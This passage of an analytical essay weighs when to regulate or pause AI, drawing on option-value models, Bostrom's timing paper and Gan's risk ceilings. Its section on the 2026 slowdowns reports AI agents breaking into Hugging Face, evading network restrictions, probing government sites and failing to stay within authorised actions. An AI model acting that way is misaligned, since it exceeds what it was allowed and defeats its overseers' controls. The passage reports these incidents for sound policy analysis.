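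According to Fagan and Khan, who study the timing of legal rules, the model favours delay when lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule is growing more valuable over time, and its immediate benefits are small. A rule against an ability that AI systems will probably not have for years fits the last two conditions well. It is doubtful, however, that the legal environment is becoming more certain, because a government that waits two years to understand today's AI systems may end up regulating quite different ones, with little of its uncertainty resolved.

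Legislators can also learn from a law by putting it into force, and one extension of the model by Parisi and colleagues allows for this. A duty to report incidents, for example, produces evidence about how often AI systems fail, which is a reason to pass it early. A ban tends to reduce the evidence available, since nobody can observe how people would have used the banned product.

### The case for not passing AI bills

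Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against new AI laws in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He responds to the common complaint that technology moves faster than law by arguing that waiting is often the best response when the gap widens. He compares a regulator to a company with a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A government can pass a rule now or wait until it knows where the problems are. Passing the rule uses up the option, so the rule's benefits have to cover that loss as well as its ordinary costs.

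Rinehart also argues that AI would still be regulated during a wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He concedes that waiting leaves companies unsure what rules they will eventually face, and thinks this helps explain why large technology firms ask for federal laws. But he believes hurried state laws could be worse for everyone than this uncertainty.

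This argument works well for many of the harms AI causes now. If a company's software rejects job applicants unfairly, existing discrimination law applies, courts can award compensation, and legislators can study the cases before writing more specific laws. Rinehart's tools are less effective when compensation comes too late to help. A recall, for instance, can't retrieve model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

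He anticipates the objection that some risks are too great to wait for more information, and answers that existing tools are strong, that speculative risks are a matter for the federal government, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". The post contains no argument for the last claim. Early detection reduces the harm from acting late only if there is something to detect before the harm is done and somebody can respond in time. A week passed before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. That delay was tolerable for an intrusion into computer systems, but might not be for the release of a dangerous virus.

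A government that waits to keep its options open may also lose some of them. A financial option stays valid until its expiry date even if its owner does nothing, but a government without inspectors, tests or legal powers may find that it can't regulate when it wants to. Like Rinehart, *Radical Optionality* argues against detailed rules written in advance. Its example is America's Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. But it recommends that governments use the wait to build their capacity to regulate, with taxpayers paying instead of developers.

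The essay goes too far in saying that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount. It argues that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some improvement would justify it, given how much is at stake. Like any argument from an extremely high R, this would justify almost every measure, and it gives a government no way to decide which to fund first. The more modest point, that Rinehart's option is worth little unless someone pays to maintain it, still holds.

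### When harm is irreversible too

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, only development is permanent. Fisher and Hanemann considered a case where waiting to protect the environment can also do permanent harm, using the example of a polluted lake. When sewage feeds a lake, algae spread and trout decline. If the authorities then cut off the sewage, the lake may recover slowly or not at all, because the algae go on recycling the nutrients and other fish may have taken the trout's place. Acting now therefore has option value, since the authorities can allow pollution again if the controls prove needless, but may never get the trout back if they wait too long.

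To work out which side it favours, they ask how much later information would be worth to the planner after each choice. The option value of a choice is how much more that information is worth after that choice than after the other. In the valley, later information is worth 2 units to a planner who has left the land alone and nothing to one who has built the dam, so the option value favours waiting. In the lake, it favours control. If both choices are completely permanent, later information is worth nothing either way, so the option value is zero and the planner simply compares expected costs.

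This can reverse the advice for the developer with a two-month test. If nobody can lift the restriction, waiting for the result without protection costs 0.55, against 0.8 for restricting the model now. But suppose a thief may copy the weights of a dangerous model during those two months, so that the harm continues for the rest of the year whatever the developer does. If the chance of theft is above about 18%, restricting the model now has the lower cost. If theft is certain, waiting costs 1.9, which is worse than never restricting the model, because the developer suffers all the harm and may still restrict a safe model afterwards.

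In many AI decisions, both acting and waiting can be hard to reverse, because a law may become entrenched and so may the industry it was meant to govern. Rinehart considers only the permanence of the law. People who want immediate restrictions often make the opposite mistake, treating the harm as permanent and the restriction as easy for a government to drop.

*Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) describes the same conflict in climate policy. Companies cannot recover what they spend on cutting emissions, which is a reason to wait, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for hundreds of years, which is a reason to act. The paper concludes that the combined effect of uncertainty and permanence is ambiguous.

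Different kinds of uncertainty can push the timing of action in opposite directions. In one model, a planner must decide when to make a single, permanent cut in emissions. The damage done by each unit of pollution fluctuates from month to month around an upward or downward trend. The planner can't see this trend and has to infer it from the fluctuations. Larger fluctuations lead the planner to act later on average, which is the usual result about the value of waiting. Steeper possible trends, which make long-run costs less certain, lead the planner to act earlier. Whether uncertainty justifies delay therefore depends on what is unknown. For AI misuse, month-to-month noise in the number of incidents is a reason to collect more data, but doubt about whether incidents are about to grow rapidly may be a reason to hurry.

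### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In all these examples, the information arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann explicitly assume that it comes with time or from a separate research programme, whatever the authority does about the lake. Evidence about AI, however, often comes from people using it. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the only way to deal properly with the risks is to "ship product and learn". Economists who have modelled AI regulation reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

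*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the adoption of a technology that could do great damage if misused and may be hard to abandon once adopted. Society learns about these risks over time. In the model, the best adoption path is gradual and usually *convex*, which means slow at first and faster later, as society becomes more confident that the technology is safe. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because although it promises more, it would also do more damage if it went wrong. Private firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of that damage. Regulation that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough, so the best policy would probably have to distinguish between uses of AI.

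The economist Joshua Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the assumption that researchers can establish whether AI is safe without anyone using it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that harm shows up only through use. In his model, if AI is harmful, the chance of noticing during the first of two periods equals the share of possible uses for which people have adopted it. Adopting AI for half its possible uses therefore gives a 50% chance of discovering the harm, and full adoption makes discovery certain.

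Gans then asks how much AI to adopt in the first period. If AI can be withdrawn, the best choice is to adopt it fully or not at all, because with slow adoption society takes on some of the risk without learning much. Full adoption can be worthwhile even if the expected harm in the first period exceeds the benefit, because society can stop if AI proves harmful and continue if it doesn't. If AI cannot be withdrawn, what society learns is less useful, and caution becomes more attractive.

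The next table applies his payoffs to a technology that brings 1 unit of benefit per period and, if it is harmful, also does 10 units of harm per period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. These figures are invented.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best adoption if use teaches nothing | Best first step if reversible | Best first step if irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | full | full | full |
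| 8% | full | full | 65% |
| 11% | none | full | 44% |
| 15% | none | full | none |
| 20% | none | none | none |

If society cannot learn from using AI, it should adopt AI when the chance of harm is below 10%, which is the 1/(1 + R) rule with R = 9. The chance to learn from use raises this limit to about 17% if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only below about 5.5%, and partial adoption is best from there up to about 12%. (The draft's formulas give 21% instead of 17% and 14% instead of 12%, but its own payoffs do not support those figures.) Irreversible adoption is therefore still worth starting at an 11% chance of harm, above the 10% limit without learning, because only the part already adopted is permanent and society can choose not to adopt more.

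These limits depend heavily on how long the future is compared with the trial. In Gans's model, the second period counts for less than the first. If it counted for five times as much as the first, as it might if a one-year trial guided the following five years, the limit for reversible adoption would rise to 40%. A short trial of something that people might use for decades can therefore be worth quite a high risk.

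But the model also assumes that learning is easy. Full use is certain to reveal any harm by the end of the first period, and harm is proportional to use, so a trial can cause at most one period's damage. These assumptions may be reasonable for some of the concerns Gans has in mind, such as misinformation, but they are less reasonable for an ability that only a few people would ever misuse, because years could pass without a visible sign of danger.

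Acemoglu and Lensman are therefore right about some harms and Gans about others. Before releasing a model, a developer can run a controlled trial to test whether it gives novices useful help with a biological weapon. A laboratory can't easily establish whether millions of people will become dependent on a chatbot, because dependence develops through use over time. So delaying release is a better way to learn about weapons risks than about dependence.

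### Trying it on a few people first

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a middle way between waiting and full release. In the model, which has not been peer-reviewed, a developer can first release its AI system to a limited number of users. Having more users raises the chance of learning about the system's risks, but each additional user raises it by less than the one before. After the trial, the developer or a regulator decides whether to release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

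If the expected harm is small enough, the best policy is to release the system immediately, without a trial. Otherwise, the regulator should allow a trial whose size depends on how the expected gain from learning compares with the expected loss from exposing one more user. Suppose there are a million potential users, a trial of 10,000 is certain to produce information, and cutting a trial to a quarter of its size halves the chance of learning anything. The best trial then has 2,500 people if the gain from learning for each future user is 1% of the net loss for each trial user, and 10,000 if it is 2%.

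Without regulation, developers would run larger trials than this and release systems too readily, partly because most of the harm falls on other people. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. Economists usually recommend charging firms for the harm they cause, but a firm that sincerely believes its product is harmless expects to pay nothing and isn't deterred. A regulator could set higher charges for more optimistic firms, but firms would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimists. A cap on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what anyone believes.

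Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented the paper, people found it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a similar scheme, called a *sandbox*, in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed.

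The scheme works only if the system can be withdrawn. If release is permanent, Guerreiro and colleagues find no role for trials, and the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. Gans finds a role for partial adoption even then, because he treats each use as a separate commitment. That assumption fits a technology that spreads gradually from one industry to another. The assumption Guerreiro and colleagues make fits the publication of weights, since a developer can't publish a model to 2,500 people and be confident that it stays with them.

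A limited trial also protects people only if the harm grows with the number of users, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test and had no customers. When a single copy of an AI model could cause the harm, the useful limits are on what the model can reach and do, and restricting the number of users may achieve very little.

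### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026), combines learning by waiting with learning by use. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, for example by training larger models or reaching more customers, and it can never scale back. The firm learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for several years. Neither a long wait without users nor a sudden mass release would reveal it in time.

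The regulator does not know how much the firm has learned, and it suspects that the firm cares less than society does about harm, or more about success. It could tax the technology, ban it above a certain level, or combine these policies. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it can do no better, in the worst case, than an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date, which the regulator revises as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information.

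If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than the path it would choose itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. If the firm knows more and wants to go faster than the cap, the cap stops it. If it chooses to go slower, it must have learned something that makes holding back worthwhile, and because the firm is less cautious than society, society would want to hold back too. A regulator therefore only has to leave the firm free to slow down, and does not need to discover everything the firm knows.

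Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, this policy is the only one a regulator would still want to follow at every later date, if the technology can take only a limited number of levels. Under other policies, a firm that expects the regulator to give way might expand or stall to influence the next rule, and a regulator might abandon its own plan once the technology had spread. The policy should appeal to legislators who worry about entrenchment, since the cap is meant to move and revising it doesn't break a promise.

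The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a regulator who knew a good deal about a firm might do better on average with a policy designed for that firm. The result also assumes that firms are less cautious than society. When liability makes a firm too cautious, which Choi and colleagues showed can happen, a cap cannot encourage it to move faster. The regulator also needs to be able to enforce the cap and estimate how fast it would choose to go itself, which again requires prepared institutions. A regulator with poor information would set a poor cap, and the theorem shows only that no other policy would have a better guarantee given the same information.

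### When the harm is the evidence

In the hardest case, people can learn of the danger only from the disaster itself. A small trial doesn't help if a single user could cause the disaster, and laboratory testing doesn't help if nobody knows how to design a test that the model can't recognize as one.

Use without incident does provide some reassurance, but it has a price. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the developer would be willing to leave it unrestricted for good if that chance fell to 10%. The developer releases it and waits. Either a disaster happens, and everyone knows that the model was dangerous, or enough time passes without one for the chance to fall to 10%. Before the release these outcomes must average out to the original 20%, so if *r* is the chance of a disaster on the way,

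*r* × 100% + (1 − *r*) × 10% = 20%,

which gives an *r* of about 11%. In general, lowering the probability from *p* to *q* by waiting for a disaster that doesn't come means accepting a (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) chance of the disaster. A slower release spreads this risk over a longer period but can't reduce it.

Waiting can also yield information very slowly. If a dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing the disaster in any month, a year without a disaster lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 16%. Lowering it to 10% takes more than three years, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model. In that case, waiting amounts to leaving the model unrestricted, and the developer can justify it only if that would be the right choice with no new information expected.

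The calculation assumes that a disaster is the only sign of danger. Fisher and Hanemann suggested watching the lower forms of life in a lake as a "leading indicator" for the trout, because algae respond to pollution long before the fish disappear. For AI, the equivalents might be failed attacks, or small thefts that use the methods a large one would need. If such signs reliably come first, the calculation no longer holds, and spending money to find and check them can provide information before the harm occurs. Until that reliability is established, a period without such signs is only weak evidence of safety.

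## How long a deliberate slowdown is worth its cost

Developers can delay when AI reaches a dangerous capability threshold by slowing down, and governments can order them to. Filters and locked buildings do not affect this timing. The extra time is useful if people spend it making AI safer. But everyone goes without more capable AI in the meantime, and a slowdown does not make existing systems less dangerous.

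### What one more month buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan uses a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *State hazard* is the danger per month of having AI systems of a given capability in the world. *Step hazard* is the danger of each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows.

A laboratory that goes through the same stages at half the speed spends twice as long at each one, which doubles its total state hazard. Its step hazard stays the same because it takes the same steps. Slowing down therefore makes a catastrophe more likely unless safety work in the added time outweighs the longer exposure. A complete pause adds no step hazard, but the state hazard continues.

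One more month of delay is worth its cost if

*m* × *A* > *w* + *b*.

Here *A* is the total hazard still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of safety work removes, *w* is the state hazard of spending that month with existing systems, and *b* is the value of the benefits people forgo by waiting, relative to the harm of a catastrophe.

In a hypothetical example, the hazard *A* is 0.3, which means a 26% chance of catastrophe, since a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). If a month of safety work reduces *A* by 5%, or 0.015, and existing systems add 0.002 of hazard during that month, the delay reduces the total hazard by 0.013. The delay is then worthwhile unless having better AI a month sooner is worth more than 1.3% of the loss from a catastrophe.

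The length of slowdown that is worth its cost can change as development proceeds. State hazard tends to rise with capability, so each month of waiting becomes more dangerous. Less hazard also remains ahead for new safety knowledge to reduce. But safety research may become more productive, because researchers can study the systems they are worried about.

### Bostrom's surgery

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focuses on the benefits lost by waiting. He asks when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should arrive if the only aim is to benefit people alive today. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* view because it gives no weight to people who might be born later. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery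 on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

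In the next model, safety work lowers the risk each year, so waiting may pay. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes 5 percentage points of risk. It also exposes the average person to a 2.5% chance of dying first, but that person had only an even chance of surviving the launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it and costs more, until the two balance at a risk of

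(*d* − *d′*) / (*d* + *r*),

where *d* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *d′* is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. For a 10% yearly fall, *r* is 0.105 and the balance comes at a risk of about 19%. The table gives the result for other rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
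| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A deliberate slowdown is worth its cost only for a short time if safety research is nearly useless, because waiting achieves little, or if the research is very productive, because the work is soon done. Between these extremes, a slowdown of more than a decade can be worthwhile.

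Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. If they discount the future by 3% a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, while dying soon still counts almost in full. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait lengthens from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait drops to zero. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years.

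Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the work. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year or less after some further years. In one case, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. The best plan is then to pause once AGI exists, for about nine months if today's risk is 20% and for 1.3 years if it is 50%.

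If the planner can also bring AGI forward, it is often best to do so. In the case with a 20% risk, the best plan would be to have AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The most productive safety work would then start sooner, and fewer people would die waiting.

He also lets the planner run safety tests during the pause and launch when the results are good enough. The tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. In one scenario they lengthen it from 1.3 years to an average of 3.2 and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another they shorten it from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the risk. People do better on average with the tests in both scenarios.

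Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy, and he lists many ways a real pause could do harm. People may see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. Work may move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that progress is faster and more dangerous when the pause ends. A temporary ban may become permanent. He sees fewer of these problems when a leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But he acknowledges that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, which makes a pause of 1.3 years hard to arrange without an agreement between rivals.

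### Objections to Bostrom's answer

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI, finds the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left analyzing their interests for later. Häggström sees this as a way to avoid responsibility for the conclusion, since policymakers may read the paper as advice.

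Bostrom replied to similar criticism in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a better view, so it is worth working out. He added that governments act more as if they care about their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that giving future people less weight is far from indifference to human extinction, and that governments plan decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change.

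The critic's point matters because even a modest concern for the future makes the best wait much longer. Suppose that, for each person alive, humanity's survival counts for as much as that person's own 1,400 years of life. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's second model rises from 8 months to about 7 years. If humanity's survival counts for ten times as much, the best wait is nearly 28 years, by which time half the people now alive would have died. These figures leave out other threats to humanity, which would shorten the wait.

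Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's welfare without asking what they want. He doubts many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe to live to 1,000, and he thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Other readers pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a longer wait, but said that concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one. He thought the wish for the world to continue belonged in the analysis he had set aside. He also replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

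Bostrom's answer about parents and children covers only people alive now and doesn't address consent. People alive today also have opposing interests. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula's best wait is about 4 months for someone with 10 years to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years to live. He acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to people who are worse off, such as the old and the sick, would generally favour an earlier launch.

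Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 50% chance that everyone dies is as bad as certain death for half of humanity, with 1,400 years for the survivors. Someone who accepts the comparison with surgery may still reject the certain death of half of humanity, since a surgical patient risks only his or her own life.

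The best wait also depends on assumptions about medicine. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, the best wait with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year would be nearly 11 years instead of 8 months. If new treatments for ageing arrived before superintelligence, people would have less reason to hurry. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a fall in the death rate to the level he expects after superintelligence lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

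Häggström doesn't dispute the assumed rates of safety progress, but the best length of delay depends heavily on them. If the risk starts at 50%, it is best not to wait at all if the risk falls by 1% a year, to wait over nine years if it falls by 10%, and to wait less than two years if it falls by 90%. Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI relies on a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, which is plausible but has never been observed. A developer who follows that advice and finds that safety work on the finished system is slow will have given up years of preparation and will have a more dangerous system on hand while deciding what to do.

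### Promising low risk and a short delay

Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. He asks whether a regulator who doesn't know how productive it is can promise to keep both the monthly risk and the delay below fixed limits. He takes both limits from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which suggests allowing each company at most a 1% existential risk per month and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

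His scenario covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The hazard is capped at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. No stage of development may come more than 12 months late, so the whole period can last at most 30 months.

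Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. In Gan's scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety, so the safety work takes at least 17.2 months.

If safety research were less productive, the work would take proportionally longer. It would fill all 30 months at 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the productivity Gan assumes. Below that level, for example at half the assumed productivity, no policy can keep both promises.

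Even productivity at 0.57 of the assumed value may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI. Gan describes a policy that includes development. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then follows the same development path as it would have at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety work. This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Gan's results do not settle whether any policy can fulfill them between 0.57 and 0.69.

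At 0.69, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from AI services over five years. The loss would feel larger than that, since customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. It is only 13% because services grow so quickly that the first two years account for about 7% of the five-year total. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start. Customers then lose 4.1%, and the remaining risk is again 8%.

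Gan says these inputs are judgments, and nobody has measured them. The productivity figure comes from the AI Futures Project's view that a system of risk assessments and caps would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that an ordinary month of safety research must then remove 8.3% of all later hazard. A regulator can't check whether real research reaches 0.57 of that figure without a way to measure how much hazard the research removes.

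The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is also high compared with other estimates. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. He lowers the ceiling in line with the risk, which leaves the required productivity unchanged. But if the regulator kept the same ceiling and the chance of catastrophe were 25%, the required productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35.

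A monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. A laboratory that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would face a 77% chance of catastrophe. The risk in the scenario is much lower only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

Slowing down can even do harm in Gan's scenario if safety research achieves nothing. One proposal would reserve most computing power for customers and safety research, which makes the period last 30 months instead of 18. If the research is useless, the longer period raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend more time with dangerous systems. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster.

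That last result assumes that step hazard is no greater when progress is fast. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project worry that it is greater, and that a burst of progress after a pause would be especially dangerous. If they are right, a pause needs limits on how fast development may restart.

### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom favours a pause at the end of development, while in Gan's basic scenario the best time to pause is at the start. They disagree mainly about whether safety research on today's systems will still protect people from later ones. Gan assumes at first that it will, so early work protects all later development. A month of ordinary safety work at the start removes 0.119 of total hazard and adds only 0.002 in state hazard. By about month 16 of the 18, a further month adds more hazard than it removes.

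He then lets safety research become more productive as AI improves and older knowledge lose some of its value. The table shows the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves the computing power it uses for development to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Risk if the pause starts at once | Best month to start | Risk with the best start |
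| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unchanged | all | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| three times higher | all | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| unchanged | half | 31% | 2.1 | 31% |
| three times higher | half | 30% | 9.2 | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if later research is more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, starting at once is only 3 percentage points worse. On these figures, an early pause is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which case is true, although Bostrom's burst of progress would be larger than anything in the table. A regulator who has promised a monthly ceiling also has to act before the laboratory breaks it, at about month 13 in the scenario.

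Pausing doesn't help a laboratory if a rival overtakes it during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of pause agreements, finds that a leader who pauses alone has about 12 months before its follower overtakes it, whether full-speed development would take 18 months or 36. But this result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that the follower starts six months behind and has a catch-up time of 12 months. If the leader really has only six months, it would need an agreement with its rival to spend a year on safety work without being overtaken.

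### The slowdowns of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for extra time in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). According to Gan, he thinks slower gains in capability could provide a year or two for alignment research, understanding what happens inside models, and testing. On Gan's figures, a year of all-out safety work would remove about 94% of later hazard. A year's pause would remove about 89% if companies kept serving customers as usual and moved only their development computing power to safety, but only about 40% if they gave all their computing power to customers. Anthropic has committed to the first of Amodei's three steps, admitting outside evaluators. The other two, coordination within the industry and between countries, depend on others.

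The pauses that have happened were much shorter, and they followed specific failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

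The pause seems to have done OpenAI little harm, since it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. But two weeks is also very little time for general safety research. Gan's figures imply that the pause would have cut later hazard by about 10% even if OpenAI had put all its computing power into such research, which it did not claim to do. Repairing a known fault is different, because it may take engineers only days. The fixes were incomplete, though, as another agent got past a network restriction on 20 September.

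OpenAI's response in September was broader. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, and tool use means letting it act on other software, so the pause covered existing systems as well as the training of new ones. It therefore reduced state hazard, which pausing training alone does not do. It was also more disruptive, because staff could not use their best agents for their own work.

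Reports differ on the reason for this pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) links it to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) cites incidents over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. This condition is sensible if the company can tell when the safeguards work, but in July it wrongly believed its agents were isolated.

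OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the newer model's improvements. Withholding the release protects the public from the model's mistakes in everyday use, but it does not remove the danger of running the model inside the company, where the July attack began.

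Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It announced this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into outside organisations. In February it had dropped its promise to pause when safety measures lagged behind, but it still paused when it saw a specific problem. Reports appeared around 30 November that it had also delayed a model.

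Each company acted on its own, and the pauses of known length were all far shorter than the 12 months in Gan's scenario, so they are poor evidence about the downsides of a year-long slowdown. They are better evidence that a developer can stop part of its work for a few weeks without losing its position. A few weeks may be enough to fix a faulty network filter, but both Gan's and Bostrom's figures suggest that making a dangerous model reliably safe would usually take many months or years.

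## Whether to plan for an early or a late arrival

The planning-date formula deals with one measure at a time. A government or charitable funder usually lacks the money and staff for every possible measure, so it also has to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. An emergency plan is most useful if a dangerous capability arrives next year, while a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is useful only if the capability arrives much later. People with similar forecasts can still disagree about which of the two should get the next million dollars.

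### Probability times leverage

The *leverage* of a period is how much good a given effort does if the crossing comes in that period. A planner can multiply each period's probability by its leverage, then divide each result by the total so that the shares add up to 100%. If effort does the same amount of good whenever AI arrives, the shares equal the probabilities.

Multiplier's newsletter post *Timelines to what?* works through an example based on the dates of the most important decisions about AI, because these decisions will probably be spread over the years before and after any milestone. It uses estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts about 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later, although he thinks full automation of AI research is as likely as not by March 2031. The author then assumes that a given effort does three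 times as much good before 2029, and a third as much after 2036, as it does in 2029–2036. With these weights, the period before 2029 counts for 45 out of a new total of about 103, so its share rises from 15% to 44%.

| Period | Share of importance | Shares with leverage of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 | With 2, 1, 1 and 1/2 | With 1/3, 1, 1 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 32% | 3% |
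| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 15% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% | 12% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 21% | 71% |

The last two columns, which are not in the post, show how much the results depend on the multipliers. The author concedes that the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they are adapted from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

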